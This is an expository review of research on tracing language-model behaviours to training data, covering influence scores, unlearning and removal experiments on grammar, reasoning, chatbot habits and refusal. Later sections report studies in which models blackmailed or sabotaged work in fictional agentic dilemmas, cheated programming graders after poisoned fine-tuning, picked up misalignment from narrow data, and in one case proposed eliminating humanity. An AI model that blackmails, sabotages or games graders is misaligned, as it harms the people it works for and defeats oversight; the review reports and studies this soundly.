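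In the examples the researchers read, BM25 often matched instructions that occur in many prompts. Gradient methods sometimes grouped refusals of harmful requests with answers about the model's knowledge cutoff. These share no topic, but developers train assistants to give both. Neither kind of match is simply wrong, and the study did not retrain models to test which texts mattered more. Two methods may also agree because they share a fault. The low agreement is still a practical problem because, as Schoenegger and Roth warn, someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that gives the answer they want.

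### Judging the scores by their use

Matlin and colleagues want to turn influence scores into general rules for selecting data. In November 2026, they proposed another standard, which is whether such rules lead to better decisions about pretraining data. In their comparison, a competing team with a cheaper filter would get the same total budget, so it could spend its savings on more training or more trials.

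They distinguish five claims: that a text contributed to a behaviour, that some property of the text explains the contribution, that the explanation predicts new cases, that changing the data helps, and that the data shaped a particular computation inside the model. An influence score is evidence only for the first claim. If the new rule fails, the explanation or the score behind it may be wrong, and they suggest retraining small models to find out which.

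Deng and colleagues' results bear on this standard, though not for pretraining from scratch. They used attribution to choose examples while training digit classifiers and fine-tuning Llama 3.2-1B. Estimating an example's effect just a few updates ahead worked at least as well as estimating its effect on the whole run, presumably because fewer errors accumulated.

It is sensible for a developer choosing training data to judge influence scores by their usefulness, but that is a poor test of whether the scores identify causes. A score can correctly identify what taught a model something even if adding more text of that kind wouldn't help, and a rule for selecting data could improve a model for reasons unrelated to the explanation that inspired it.

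### What would settle it for large models

A decisive experiment would extend the one by Sindlinger and colleagues. After scoring the training texts for a range of behaviours, researchers would train new models without the top-ranked texts. They would compare these with models trained without the same number of texts chosen by BM25, by similarity of meaning or at random. For each selection method, they would use several paired runs and write down the predicted changes in advance.

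If removing the top-ranked texts weakened each behaviour more than removing texts chosen by other methods, and by about the predicted amount, the scores would count as estimates of causal effect. If BM25 or a search by meaning did just as well, influence scores would take more computation without finding better texts. The scores might also identify the right texts but get the size of their effect wrong, which would make them good enough for finding suspect data but not for dividing credit or blame.

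Nobody is likely to repeat a pretraining run of several trillion tokens for this purpose. Retraining a model with a few billion parameters on a few hundred billion tokens would be more realistic, because Bordt and Pawelczyk have already retrained a small model on about that much text.

A failure would be hard to interpret if many texts taught the same thing, as with the 500 photographs of one bridge. Researchers would need to vary the number of such texts deliberately. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes a benchmark for this kind of comparison. It keeps the training procedure fixed and changes one property of the corpus at a time, such as how often information is repeated, how many texts are misleading, or how many facts the model must learn.

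## Is an ability carried by a few documents or spread across many?

The answer probably depends on the ability. A model could learn the year a library opened from a single page, but one page isn't enough to learn English grammar. Studies that count documents have shown that models answer questions about a fact more reliably when more training documents mention it. Researchers have also used influence scores to look for the sources of mathematical reasoning, social reasoning and grammar, but the studies used different models and divided the training text differently.

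### Mathematics and documents that show the method

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two models from the AI company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved simple equations. Both also calculated the slope of a line through two points. The models wrote out their steps.

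Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC to score 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, for their influence on each answer. They scored only a sample because scoring the whole corpus for a single question would take about as much computation as pretraining.

For each question, they then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer. For the smaller model, they found the answers to 55% of the factual questions but to only two of the mathematical ones, even though they also counted answers whose steps came from separate documents. For the larger model, whose factual questions were more obscure, they found the answers to 30% of the factual questions and none of the mathematical ones.

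The sample often did contain the arithmetic answers. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search of part of the sample found at least one of the steps, such as 7 − 4 = 3, in documents outside the top 500. For slopes and equations, the same search found only three steps in total. The lack of answers in the top 500 is therefore weaker evidence for those questions, since the sample may have contained hardly any.

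Documents that show how to do the calculation ranked much higher. They appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. One was a JavaScript function that calculates (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1), and another was an exam question about the same formula. Ruis and colleagues found only 20 such documents, and the same ones appeared repeatedly for different pairs of points.

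A document's influence on one question also tended to predict its influence on others of the same type. This held for three of the four combinations of model and task, but not for most pairs of factual questions. Some of the correlation came from the answers' similar layout. However, the correlation mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, so layout can't explain all of it.

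To compare answers of different lengths, Ruis and colleagues divided each score by the amount of information in the answer:

influence per unit of information = change in the answer's log-probability / −log(probability of the answer)

By this measure, a single document usually mattered less for a mathematical answer than for a factual one. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models draw on a more general set of documents when they reason.

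For the larger model, however, Ruis and colleagues found that the top-ranked documents held a bigger share of the total positive influence for reasoning than for facts. This can be true even if each document matters less for reasoning. For example, if five documents behind a fact have influences of 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6, the top one supplies a quarter of the total, whereas if five behind a calculation have influences of 3, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the top one supplies half. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence over all the documents that state it. They also warn that the result may be noise, because the top document for the question with the most concentrated influence was unrelated to that question.

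It is also possible that the models rely on rare documents that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and the relevance of the top documents supports their view. But they did not retrain the models without the top documents. They tested the scores only on fine-tuning data, where removing influential examples reduced accuracy more than removing random ones.

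The study also did not cover what the models had learned in fine-tuning. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applies influence functions to that stage and reports that examples from mathematics or programming can improve reasoning in the other field, with hard mathematics problems and easy programming problems helping most. But Ruis and colleagues found little correlation between different mathematical tasks, so it is unclear how widely a model can use what it learns from one kind of procedure.

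### Social reasoning and regions of the corpus

Nobody can write down a formula for guessing how a friend will feel after an argument, so the documents that teach this are harder to recognise. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) looked for whole regions of the training data that support such judgements in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

They consider the scores of single documents too noisy to interpret. The scores depend on rough approximations, and a document's real effect depends on what else the model has read. So they used an existing classifier to sort documents into 24 topics, such as literature or health, and 24 formats, such as news articles or question-and-answer forums. Each combination of topic and format forms one of 576 bins. They took 10,000 documents from each bin, or all of them if there were fewer, which came to 5.68 million.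 They calculated TrackStar scores for these documents and averaged them:

score of a bin on a test = average influence of its documents on the test's questions

If the errors in 10,000 scores were independent, averaging the scores would make the error a hundred times smaller. Averaging would not remove an error that affects a whole bin in the same way, such as a tendency of the method to overrate short texts.

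Matlin and colleagues used four multiple-choice tests. SocialIQA asks about everyday social situations and ARC-Challenge about science problems that require reasoning. The other two are the social science and the science and mathematics (STEM) parts of MMLU, which test knowledge. The team rescaled the scores for each test so that the average bin scores 0 and the standard deviation is 1:

| Part of the corpus | SocialIQA | ARC-Challenge | MMLU social sciences | MMLU STEM |
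|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation, all topics | +0.4 | +2.0 | +2.4 | +2.3 |
| News articles, all topics | −0.6 | −0.6 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Literature in customer-support format | +16.0 | −1.9 | −7.3 | −5.8 |

Technical documentation was the most supportive format for every test except SocialIQA, for which customer support, lists of frequently asked questions and forums were more supportive. Literature and social life were also supportive topics for SocialIQA but not for the other tests. The bin in the last row contains short questions and answers like those book clubs use.

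The SocialIQA map correlated at most 0.22 with any of the other three maps, while those three correlated at least 0.53 with one another. Knowledge of social science therefore seems to depend on much the same text as knowledge of physics, while social reasoning seems to depend on different text.

Matlin and colleagues describe the support for social reasoning as spread widely over the corpus, but their figures partly contradict this. The squares of the 576 rescaled scores add up to 576, and the book-club bin alone contributes 16², or 256, which is 44% of the variation in the SocialIQA map. Without that bin, the map's correlations with the other maps would rise to a little over one third, so SocialIQA would still stand out, but less sharply.

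The map also shows influence per document rather than in total. The book-club bin has about 34,000 documents, or 0.003% of those the team sorted. Creative writing about literature has over 300 times as many, so it would contribute more in total even if each of its documents had only a hundredth of the influence. The team left out the corpus's separate collections of code, mathematics and encyclopaedia articles because the classifier was designed for web pages. Ruis and colleagues found code and mathematics especially influential for reasoning.

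#### The unlearning check

To test whether influential text really supports an ability, Matlin and colleagues used unlearning, which is extra training that tries to make a model forget chosen documents without retraining it from scratch. They used it on the 200 documents with the most influence on a test, and separately on random documents from the same topic. They did this three times for each of the 24 topics.

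On SocialIQA, where the original model scored 80.3%, forgetting the influential documents typically lowered the score by 1.6 percentage points more than forgetting random ones. This difference is small but very unlikely to be due to chance. On MMLU STEM, the extra loss was only 0.2 points, with an uncertainty range that included zero, and the result for MMLU social sciences was not statistically significant. On ARC-Challenge, forgetting the influential documents lowered the score slightly less than forgetting random ones.

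The paper describes the two groups of documents as equal in size, but the team's data page, HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), lists 1,000 documents in the random group. If that is correct, the SocialIQA result is probably more impressive, because the other group did more damage with a fifth as many documents.

This check supports the ranking of documents within a topic more than it supports the map. Both groups came from the same topic, so the comparison can't show that literature matters more than transport, for example. The check also relied on scores for individual documents. The team considers these scores too noisy to interpret one by one, but they seem to contain some useful information when used to pick out a group. When the team made the model unlearn documents from one topic at a time, its SocialIQA performance usually fell about as much as when it unlearned documents from the whole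 corpus. The study's project page, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), states that unlearning does not identify individual documents as causes.

The map may not apply beyond Olmo 3 either. Matlin and colleagues set out to repeat the work on two other open models, Comma and DCLM, which have their own training data. On the project page, they list those results as pending and say it is still open whether the findings hold for other models. A developer therefore can't assume that book-club questions would improve another model. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) likewise warns against treating the results as a recipe, such as adding more literature.

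### Grammar and sentences without the pattern

*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Olmo 2 learned grammar far earlier in pretraining than it learned to reason about false beliefs, which requires keeping track of what someone wrongly thinks is true. One possible reason is that nearly every sentence provides some evidence about grammar.

A model can learn about a grammatical pattern from sentences that don't contain it. In "A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves", the word "themselves" has to agree with "actresses", not the nearer "Alice". Only about 0.01% of the sentences in a Wikipedia corpus have this structure. But a model can also learn something about it from "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", where "themselves" agrees with a plural subject without a clause about someone else in between. Linguists call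 sentences like this second one indirect evidence.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, searched for it systematically. The team, based at Yale, trained five small models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical patterns. For each pair of test sentences, they measured how strongly a model preferred the correct one:

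margin = log-probability of the correct sentence − log-probability of the incorrect one

loss = log(1 + e^(−margin))

They calculated every training sentence's influence on this loss. The loss gives the most weight to pairs that are difficult for the model, so a pair with a margin of 0 counts about 28 times as much as one with a margin of 4. They then used hand-written rules to set aside the sentences that contain the pattern, and treated the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, as indirect evidence for the pattern.

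Finally, they removed these sentences and trained models from scratch with the same starting parameters and data order. For comparison, they instead removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, or the 60,000 that BM25 ranked closest to the test's wording. The table shows the percentage of new test pairs that the models got right for five of the patterns.

| Correct and incorrect versions | Full corpus | Random sentences removed | BM25's choice removed | Indirect evidence removed |
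|---|---|---|---|---|
| "that grocery store", not "that grocery stores" | 94.1 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 85.6 |
| "This goose isn't", not "This goose weren't" | 92.6 | 93.1 | 93.0 | 89.9 |
| "actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves", not "herself" | 59.1 | 62.1 | 60.8 | 33.6 |
| "Only Bill would ever complain", not "Even Bill would ever complain" | 81.9 | 83.9 | 82.4 | 42.0 |
| "It's herself who Karen criticized", not "It's herself who criticized Karen" | 55.4 | 50.7 | 58.7 | 6.3 |

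Removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy by a median of about 12 percentage points more than removing random sentences did, and the drop was larger for every pattern in all five models. The effect was mostly limited to the pattern whose evidence was removed, as accuracy on another pattern typically fell by only 0.3 points.

Forgetting does not explain the very low scores. A model that had lost a pattern would guess and score about 50%, but a model that scores 6.3% nearly always picks the incorrect sentence. The filtered corpus lost sentences that favour the correct version and kept those that favour the incorrect one, and this imbalance may have caused part of the drop. Dai and colleagues accept that, for patterns the models had barely learned, removing the sentences may only have changed the models' preferences about the wording of the test.

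Some of the evidence counted as indirect is also fairly direct. The rule for agreement between "that" or "those" and a noun matches only nouns from the test's vocabulary, so it misses "those products", an ordinary example of the pattern. Dai and colleagues did not check by hand how many direct examples their rules missed.

Sentences that contain a pattern still tend to rank high. For the pattern in "There aren't many lights", as opposed to "There aren't all lights", such sentences make up 1.2% of the corpus but 90% of the 100 most influential sentences. They make up 15% of the top 60,000, and the share is even lower for most of the other patterns. A researcher who read only the top of the ranking might therefore conclude that the model had learned this pattern from direct examples, and would miss most of the sentences that support it.

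The influence was spread across many sentences, but unevenly. For two patterns, Dai and colleagues also tried removing only the 20,000 most influential sentences, which did about 60% as much damage as removing the top 60,000. Patterns that the models had learned poorly were generally damaged most, which suggests that they depended on a narrower set of sentences. Well-learned patterns, such as "This goose isn't", apparently had support from so many sentences that removing the top 60,000 did little damage.

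### What size of source the evidence supports

These studies found sources of different sizes partly because they looked for sources of different sizes. Dai and colleagues scored sentences, Ruis and colleagues scored 512-token passages, and Matlin and colleagues averaged over bins. None of them compared all these sizes for the same ability.

It makes sense to look for individual documents as the source of a rare fact, but the source of a common fact is more realistically the group of documents that state it.

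The evidence suggests that models learn simple mathematics from documents that demonstrate the procedure. A particular page of JavaScript may influence a model's answers to many questions about slope, but nobody has shown that a model trained without that page would be worse at answering them.

The evidence is most convincing for grammar, because Dai and colleagues trained 270 models with different sentences removed. Their results support tracing grammatical ability to large groups of sentences, though only in small models. This is compatible with attribution decay, which concerns single sources.

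Evidence from one model indicates that groups of documents influence social reasoning. The larger regions on the map are still mostly a hypothesis about where to look for such documents.

A better comparison would test facts, procedures, social reasoning and grammar in one open model. Researchers would retrain it without the 100 most influential texts for each ability, then without 1,000, then 10,000 and so on. Most of the loss in accuracy would come with the first removals if an ability depended on a few documents. If it depended on many, accuracy would hardly change until they had removed a large part of the corpus.

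## Does removing the traced data remove the behaviour?

The strictest test of a claimed source is to delete it, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour goes away. Influence scores and probes only estimate what would happen in that case. The retrained model needs to be compared with one that lost the same amount of random data, because training on fewer examples can weaken a behaviour whatever the examples contain:

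benefit of tracing = behaviour after random removal − behaviour after removing the traced data

If removing the traced data clearly reduces the behaviour, that is good evidence that the data helped to cause it. If removal has little or no effect, the method may have picked the wrong examples, the remaining data may teach the same thing, or the model may already have had the behaviour before this stage of training.

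Goodfire greatly reduced harmful answers by removing 30,000 traced pairs from preference data. Rosser and Lee mostly failed to get similar results with a chatbot's ordinary habits, though they had expected to succeed.

### A planted fault

Rosser and Lee's study appeared in July 2026, and Josh Engels and Neel Nanda supervised it. They ranked training examples in four ways:

- A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each example and judged whether it might encourage the behaviour, even if its topic was unrelated.
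- A probe measured how closely the model's activity on an example resembled its activity on answers that showed the behaviour strongly.
- An activity-shift method, based on Goodfire's, compared how fine-tuning had changed the model's activity on the example and on questions that bring out the behaviour.
- EK-FAC estimated the example's influence from gradients.

To check that these methods worked, they mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the mixture made a model give misaligned answers to general test questions. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and retrained the model.

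| How they chose the 6,000 examples | Share of them that were bad advice | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activity shift | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| Using the known labels | 100% | 0.0% |

Three of the four methods clearly beat random removal. The fourth, EK-FAC, beat it by only 1.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 800 answers per model. EK-FAC removed slightly more of the bad advice than the activity-shift method, so the number of bad examples left doesn't explain the results on its own. Some bad examples may do more harm than others, as Paulo and colleagues found with career advice.

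This was an easy test for the judge, because bad financial advice is recognisable to any careful reader and made up half the data.

### Seven ordinary habits

For the main experiment, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the mid-trained version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on about 25,000 example answers, a 1% sample of the data Ai2 had used for its reasoning model. To save computation, they trained only a small set of added parameters.

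Rosser and Lee chose seven behaviours that were stronger after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model used more bold text and other formatting, and it more often presented both sides of an issue, cited ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism, leaned liberal, and favoured the Chinese government's positions. It was also more likely to tell upset users that their feelings were valid, and to refuse potentially harmful requests while steering the user towards something else. Rosser and Lee wrote 100 test questions for each behaviour and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the answers.

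The researchers removed the 10% of examples that a method ranked highest for a behaviour and retrained the model, then later repeated this with the top 25%. For every behaviour except refusal, this generally worked no better than removing random examples. Removing the examples the probe ranked highest did seem to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but that retrained model was a poor assistant and showed little of the other behaviours either.

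The most surprising case is the remark that a user's feelings are valid. Only about 50 of the examples (0.2%) contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Each method removed 2,500 examples, but the remark appeared in the model's responses as often as before.

Rosser and Lee also tested the habit of presenting both sides by removing more and more data in the order the judge had given. The habit gradually declined, but it declined just as fast when they removed examples at random, so the amount of data removed seemed to matter more than which data they removed.

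### The disagreement about bold text

Bold text is the easiest of these habits to find in the data, since a pair of asterisks marks each end of it. Rosser and Lee therefore deleted the asterisks and left the examples otherwise unchanged. The retrained model used bold in as many of its answers as before.

A commenter on their post tried a quick replication with Claude's help and got a different result. Deleting the bold reduced the habit, as long as the change was not limited to the coding examples. The commenter understood the original experiment to have changed only those examples.

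The two also disagreed about how often the model used bold before fine-tuning. According to the commenter, Rosser and Lee reported bold in 29% of answers before fine-tuning and 96% after, but the commenter's replication found 69% before. If the higher figure is right, fine-tuning could have increased the use of bold much less. The commenter warned that the replication might differ in subtle ways, such as its test questions, and asked for the code. The bold-text result is therefore weak evidence until someone repeats both versions on the same questions.

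### Why refusal was different

Removing traced examples reduced refusals, and the probe and the judge were the best at finding them. Rosser and Lee then tested the effect of adding these examples. A model fine-tuned only on coding problems refused no more often than it had before fine-tuning. When they added the 25% of examples that ranked highest for refusal, it began to refuse, and did so more often than the model trained without the top 10%.

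This is the best causal evidence in the study, because the behaviour weakened without the examples and appeared when they were added. Refusal probably depends on a more distinct set of examples than the other habits do. Ai2's fine-tuning data includes collections written specifically to teach models to refuse, while nobody seems to have written a collection to teach Olmo to present both sides.

### Taught by everything, or already there?

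Rosser and Lee consider two explanations for the habits they could not remove. The model may have learned them a little from nearly every fine-tuning example, so no small part of the data matters much. Or it may have learned them before fine-tuning, as part of an assistant character that fine-tuning on almost any assistant-like answers brings out. Marks and colleagues describe post-training in much the same way.

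Both explanations predict that removing a tenth of the data will do little, but the results of training on a narrow subject fit the second one better. When Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the model only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems, it still developed most of the habits, including the liberal lean. Solutions to programming exercises seem unlikely to teach political opinions, though they may contain traces of the habits of the models that wrote them.

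A more direct test is to check whether the model had the habits before fine-tuning. This is difficult to measure because a mid-trained model's answers often stray from the question. Only 14.5% of them were usable as an assistant's answers, compared with 49% after the small fine-tuning run and 98% for Ai2's published fine-tuned model. Rosser and Lee adjusted for this by starting the model's reasoning with "Okay," or by counting only usable answers. The difference between the mid-trained and fine-tuned models then disappeared for several habits, but remained substantial for bold text, refusal and validating feelings.

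The researchers also took answers from Ai2's fine-tuned model, cut them off just before a habit appeared, and had the mid-trained model continue them. The mid-trained model usually showed the habit too, except when the habit was refusing or validating feelings.

The assistant-character explanation works well for habits such as presenting both sides, but poorly for validating feelings, which fine-tuning seems to have taught. Yet that habit persisted after 10% of the data was removed. Many examples may each have contributed a little to it, or all four methods may have missed the important ones.

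The model could have learned the habits in mid-training. The mid-training data already includes worked reasoning and Tulu 3, an earlier collection of example answers that Ai2 used to build part of the fine-tuning data. Removing an example from the fine-tuning data may therefore leave a similar one in the mid-training data.

Rosser and Lee reduced this problem by starting again from the model before mid-training. It needed four times as much fine-tuning to become a coherent assistant, and then showed mostly the same habits. Removing traced data now worked somewhat better, especially for the habit of validating feelings. But the models that showed less of a habit were often worse assistants overall, so some of this improvement may not be specific to the habit.

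The experiment's small size also limits what it can show. A short fine-tuning run on a hundredth of the data may mostly bring out what a model has already learned, while the full run has more opportunity to teach it something new.

#### When values change during training

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (July 2026) describes how the values of Olmo 3 7B Instruct, a version of the model that answers without long reasoning, changed during training. The researchers used 43,960 questions that each require a choice between two of 265 values. A language model judged which value each answer favoured, and the researchers used the results to rank the values after every training stage.

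The ranking changed most during instruction fine-tuning and preference training. It changed less during an earlier round of fine-tuning on worked reasoning, and hardly at all during reinforcement learning, perhaps because that stage used only tasks with checkable answers. Values related to safety rose during fine-tuning, then fell during preference training.

This seems to contradict the idea that an assistant's character is complete before fine-tuning, but the two studies agree better than they first appear to. Most of the change in preference training was a lower tendency to refuse, according to a summary published by MATS, the fellowship programme that supported both studies. Refusal was also the one behaviour that Rosser and Lee could reliably reduce by removing data.

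The values study also provides some support for the idea that lessons are spread thinly across the data. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a shorter version of the work, Sun, Conmy and Engels predicted the changes from the preference data alone, with a rank correlation of 0.74. The longer version reports that such predictions stay much the same when they use only 1% of a dataset. If almost any 1% of the data leads to the same prediction, removing 10% can't be expected to change much.

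The remaining examples also matter because some of them counteract the behaviour. Fine-tuning Olmo on only the safer half of a collection of real conversations made its values safer than fine-tuning it on the whole collection. A ranking of individual examples does not show why the examples on one side outweigh those on the other.

Other evidence suggests that models acquire values early. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading open reward models, which developers use to score answers during post-training. The models differed significantly in the human values they favoured, and the paper traces these biases to the language models that the reward models were built on.

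### Replacing answers instead of removing them

Google DeepMind's *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026) describes a test that changes examples in the data rather than removing them. It covers three traits of the company's Gemini models: doubting that the year was really 2026, blackmailing someone in an artificial test where the model acts on its own and has the opportunity to do so, and expressing negative emotion when a user repeatedly told the model it was wrong.

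The team fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's data. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, the fine-tuned model doubted the date and was willing to blackmail. Both traits were much weaker when it was trained on the answers in Olmo's data, which other models had written. The negative emotion differed little between the two sets of answers, so it may come from the prompts or from pretraining.

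The researchers then selected 734 prompts as relevant to date confusion because at least one of the two answers mentioned a date, and 540 as relevant to blackmail because at least one answer involved role-play.

| Answers to the chosen prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo data | The trait appears |
| Olmo data | Gemini's | The trait largely disappears |
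| Prompts removed | Gemini's | Almost no effect |

The replacements show that these prompts can create or prevent the trait, even though the removal test alone would make them seem unimportant. Google DeepMind suggests that when the clearest examples are missing, the model learns from related behaviour in the rest of Gemini's answers. Replacement answers give the model examples of different behaviour in the same situation.

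On this view, removing a few examples is a suitable test only for a behaviour that depends on a few examples. If any large enough part of the data can produce the behaviour, each part will look unnecessary, because the rest can still produce it.

The blackmail results are less clear than those for dates. Almost every replacement the team tried affected blackmail, including one that used Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts. Olmo may also avoid blackmail only because it is not capable enough to notice the opportunity.

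All these experiments concern fine-tuning, which is a sensible place to look. In another post, Google DeepMind reports that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini seem to come from pretraining and fine-tuning together, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. It cautions that this may not hold for other models.

### A habit that outlived its source

OpenAI's widely used models kept mentioning goblins after the company retired the "Nerdy" personality, which had produced most of the mentions, in March 2026. The mentions first became rarer in GPT-5.4 Thinking. But GPT-5.5, which never had that personality, mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did outside the Nerdy setting.

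GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company could only add an instruction to Codex, its programming assistant, telling the model to avoid such creatures. Removing the personality could not undo what the new model had already learned.

Deciding what to filter out was also difficult. OpenAI found that the models also overused raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, so a search for "goblin" alone would have missed part of the habit. Most mentions of frogs, however, were legitimate. OpenAI's account gives no figures for a model trained entirely after its fix, so it does not show how well the removal worked.

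### Removing knowledge from pretraining

Removal has worked better for specialised knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text on biology topics that could be misused. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. They kept the total amount of training the same by repeating some of the remaining text.

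The filtered models did about as badly as guessing on one test of the unwanted knowledge, in which they had to recognise an answer without seeing the alternatives. Their general abilities did not noticeably suffer. The knowledge seems to have been missing rather than just suppressed, because the models were slow to acquire it even when the researchers fine-tuned them on 300 million tokens of relevant text. They could still use such information when it was in the prompt.

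O'Brien and colleagues chose the text by topic rather than tracing it from the model's answers. Their result shows that the source lay somewhere in a large group of documents, but not which ones mattered.

Filtering has worked less well for toxic language and for compliance with harmful requests. Models pretrained on less toxic text are sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the corpus, but not propensities, or general tendencies in behaviour. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) supports part of this distinction. Removing toxic text makes it harder to train a model to handle toxic requests properly, but models that had lost a particular capability learned to refuse better than unfiltered ones.

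However, refusal is also a propensity, and Rosser and Lee reduced it. Whether removing data works may depend on how many examples teach a behaviour and how easily a filter can recognise them, rather than on whether the behaviour involves knowledge.

It is also uncertain how well the method works for larger models. An Anthropic employee who works on misuse wrote on X that the company had found relatively small effects from removing only very specific information, and that removing enough to make a real difference would probably have made the models much less useful for science. The post gives no details of the experiments, so they are hard to compare with those of O'Brien and colleagues.

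### Adding data instead

Developers can also test an explanation by adding data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged work in fictional dilemmas. They concluded that this happened mainly because safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, not because some part of post-training had accidentally encouraged it. When Claude had to act on its own, it fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, probably including science fiction.

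The researchers first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% when the researchers increased the data to 85 million tokens.

A set of just 3 million tokens, in which users face ethical problems and Claude advises them, did equally well, although it contained no dilemmas for the AI. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for it, the rate was 19%.

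To test the role of pretraining, researchers trained a model on documents about those principles and on stories about AIs that behave well, then gave it some general chat training. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

These results make it plausible that the model's expectations about AIs contributed to the behaviour. Another clue is that Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name. But new stories could outweigh an old tendency whatever its cause. Testing removal would require pretraining a model without the science fiction, which Kutasov and colleagues did not do.

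If they are right about the gap, removing data could have revealed at most half of the cause. The other half was that the training data lacked a certain kind of example, and ranking the existing documents cannot reveal what is missing.

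## Can a reader see in the data what a model will learn from it?

People who search a corpus, read samples of it or ask a language model to judge each document all assume they can tell from a text what a model will learn from it. They usually can for a fact such as the capital of Mali. Since 2025, however, researchers have found several cases where they can't. These cases may help explain why Rosser and Lee could remove so few habits by deleting the examples that seemed to show them.

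### Narrow examples with broad effects

In emergent misalignment, a reader can see that the training examples are bad, but not how far their effect will spread. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments by Betley and colleagues. Training on insecure code made models misbehave in general, and training on facts about Hitler made a model adopt his persona.

The size of the effect is hard to guess from the data. In the experiments described earlier, bad career advice had a strong effect on Olmo 3 7B, while insecure code had little effect on Qwen2.5-7B.

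Part of the explanation is inside the model. Kowal and colleagues traced the behaviour to training examples through a single "evil" direction in the model's activity. If a model uses the same direction for malicious code, malicious advice and malicious politics, strengthening it for one also strengthens it for the others. Shone and Dunlap report that comparing a model's neurons before and after fine-tuning helps auditors find hidden behaviours of this kind.

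A reader who knows what to look for can still find this kind of data. Draganov and colleagues told a language model how Betley's Hitler dataset worked, and the model picked out every example. It did equally well on a dataset about Israeli dishes, where a comparison of word frequencies found nothing.

Even an informed reader who judges each example separately may mispredict what a model will learn. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at programming tasks. Each example came with an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. When the researchers gave the trained model this instruction, 7% of its answers were misaligned, about the same as before training. When they diluted the data with clean examples that had an ordinary instruction, so that only 20% of the mixture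 was bad, the rate rose to 16%.

The proposed explanation is that the task and the special instruction always appear together in the bad examples, so the model associates the bad behaviour with the task. Clean examples of a similar task rule this out, and the model associates the behaviour with the instruction instead. What the model learns from the bad examples therefore depends on the rest of the data.

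### A preference passed on through numbers

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues described it in 2025 and published a later version in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, the researchers instructed GPT-4.1 to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering out any reference to owls, they trained a second model, the student, on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students trained on numbers from a neutral model.

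Worse traits can spread in the same way. One student proposed to end suffering by eliminating humanity.

The effect usually appears only when the teacher and the student start from the same model. Draganov and colleagues note that it almost disappeared when researchers trained a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o.

In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) summarise Cloud and colleagues' gradient-based explanation of this. If the two models start with the same parameters, the training step that makes the student imitate the teacher's output also moves it towards the teacher's trait.

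A model with two parameters, *a* and *b*, shows how this can happen. Suppose both start at 0, the model's answer to every number question is *a* + *b*, and its fondness for owls is *a*. Someone makes a teacher by setting *a* to 1, so the teacher now answers number questions with 1. The student starts from 0 and 0 and learns to copy that answer:

loss = ½(a + b − 1)²

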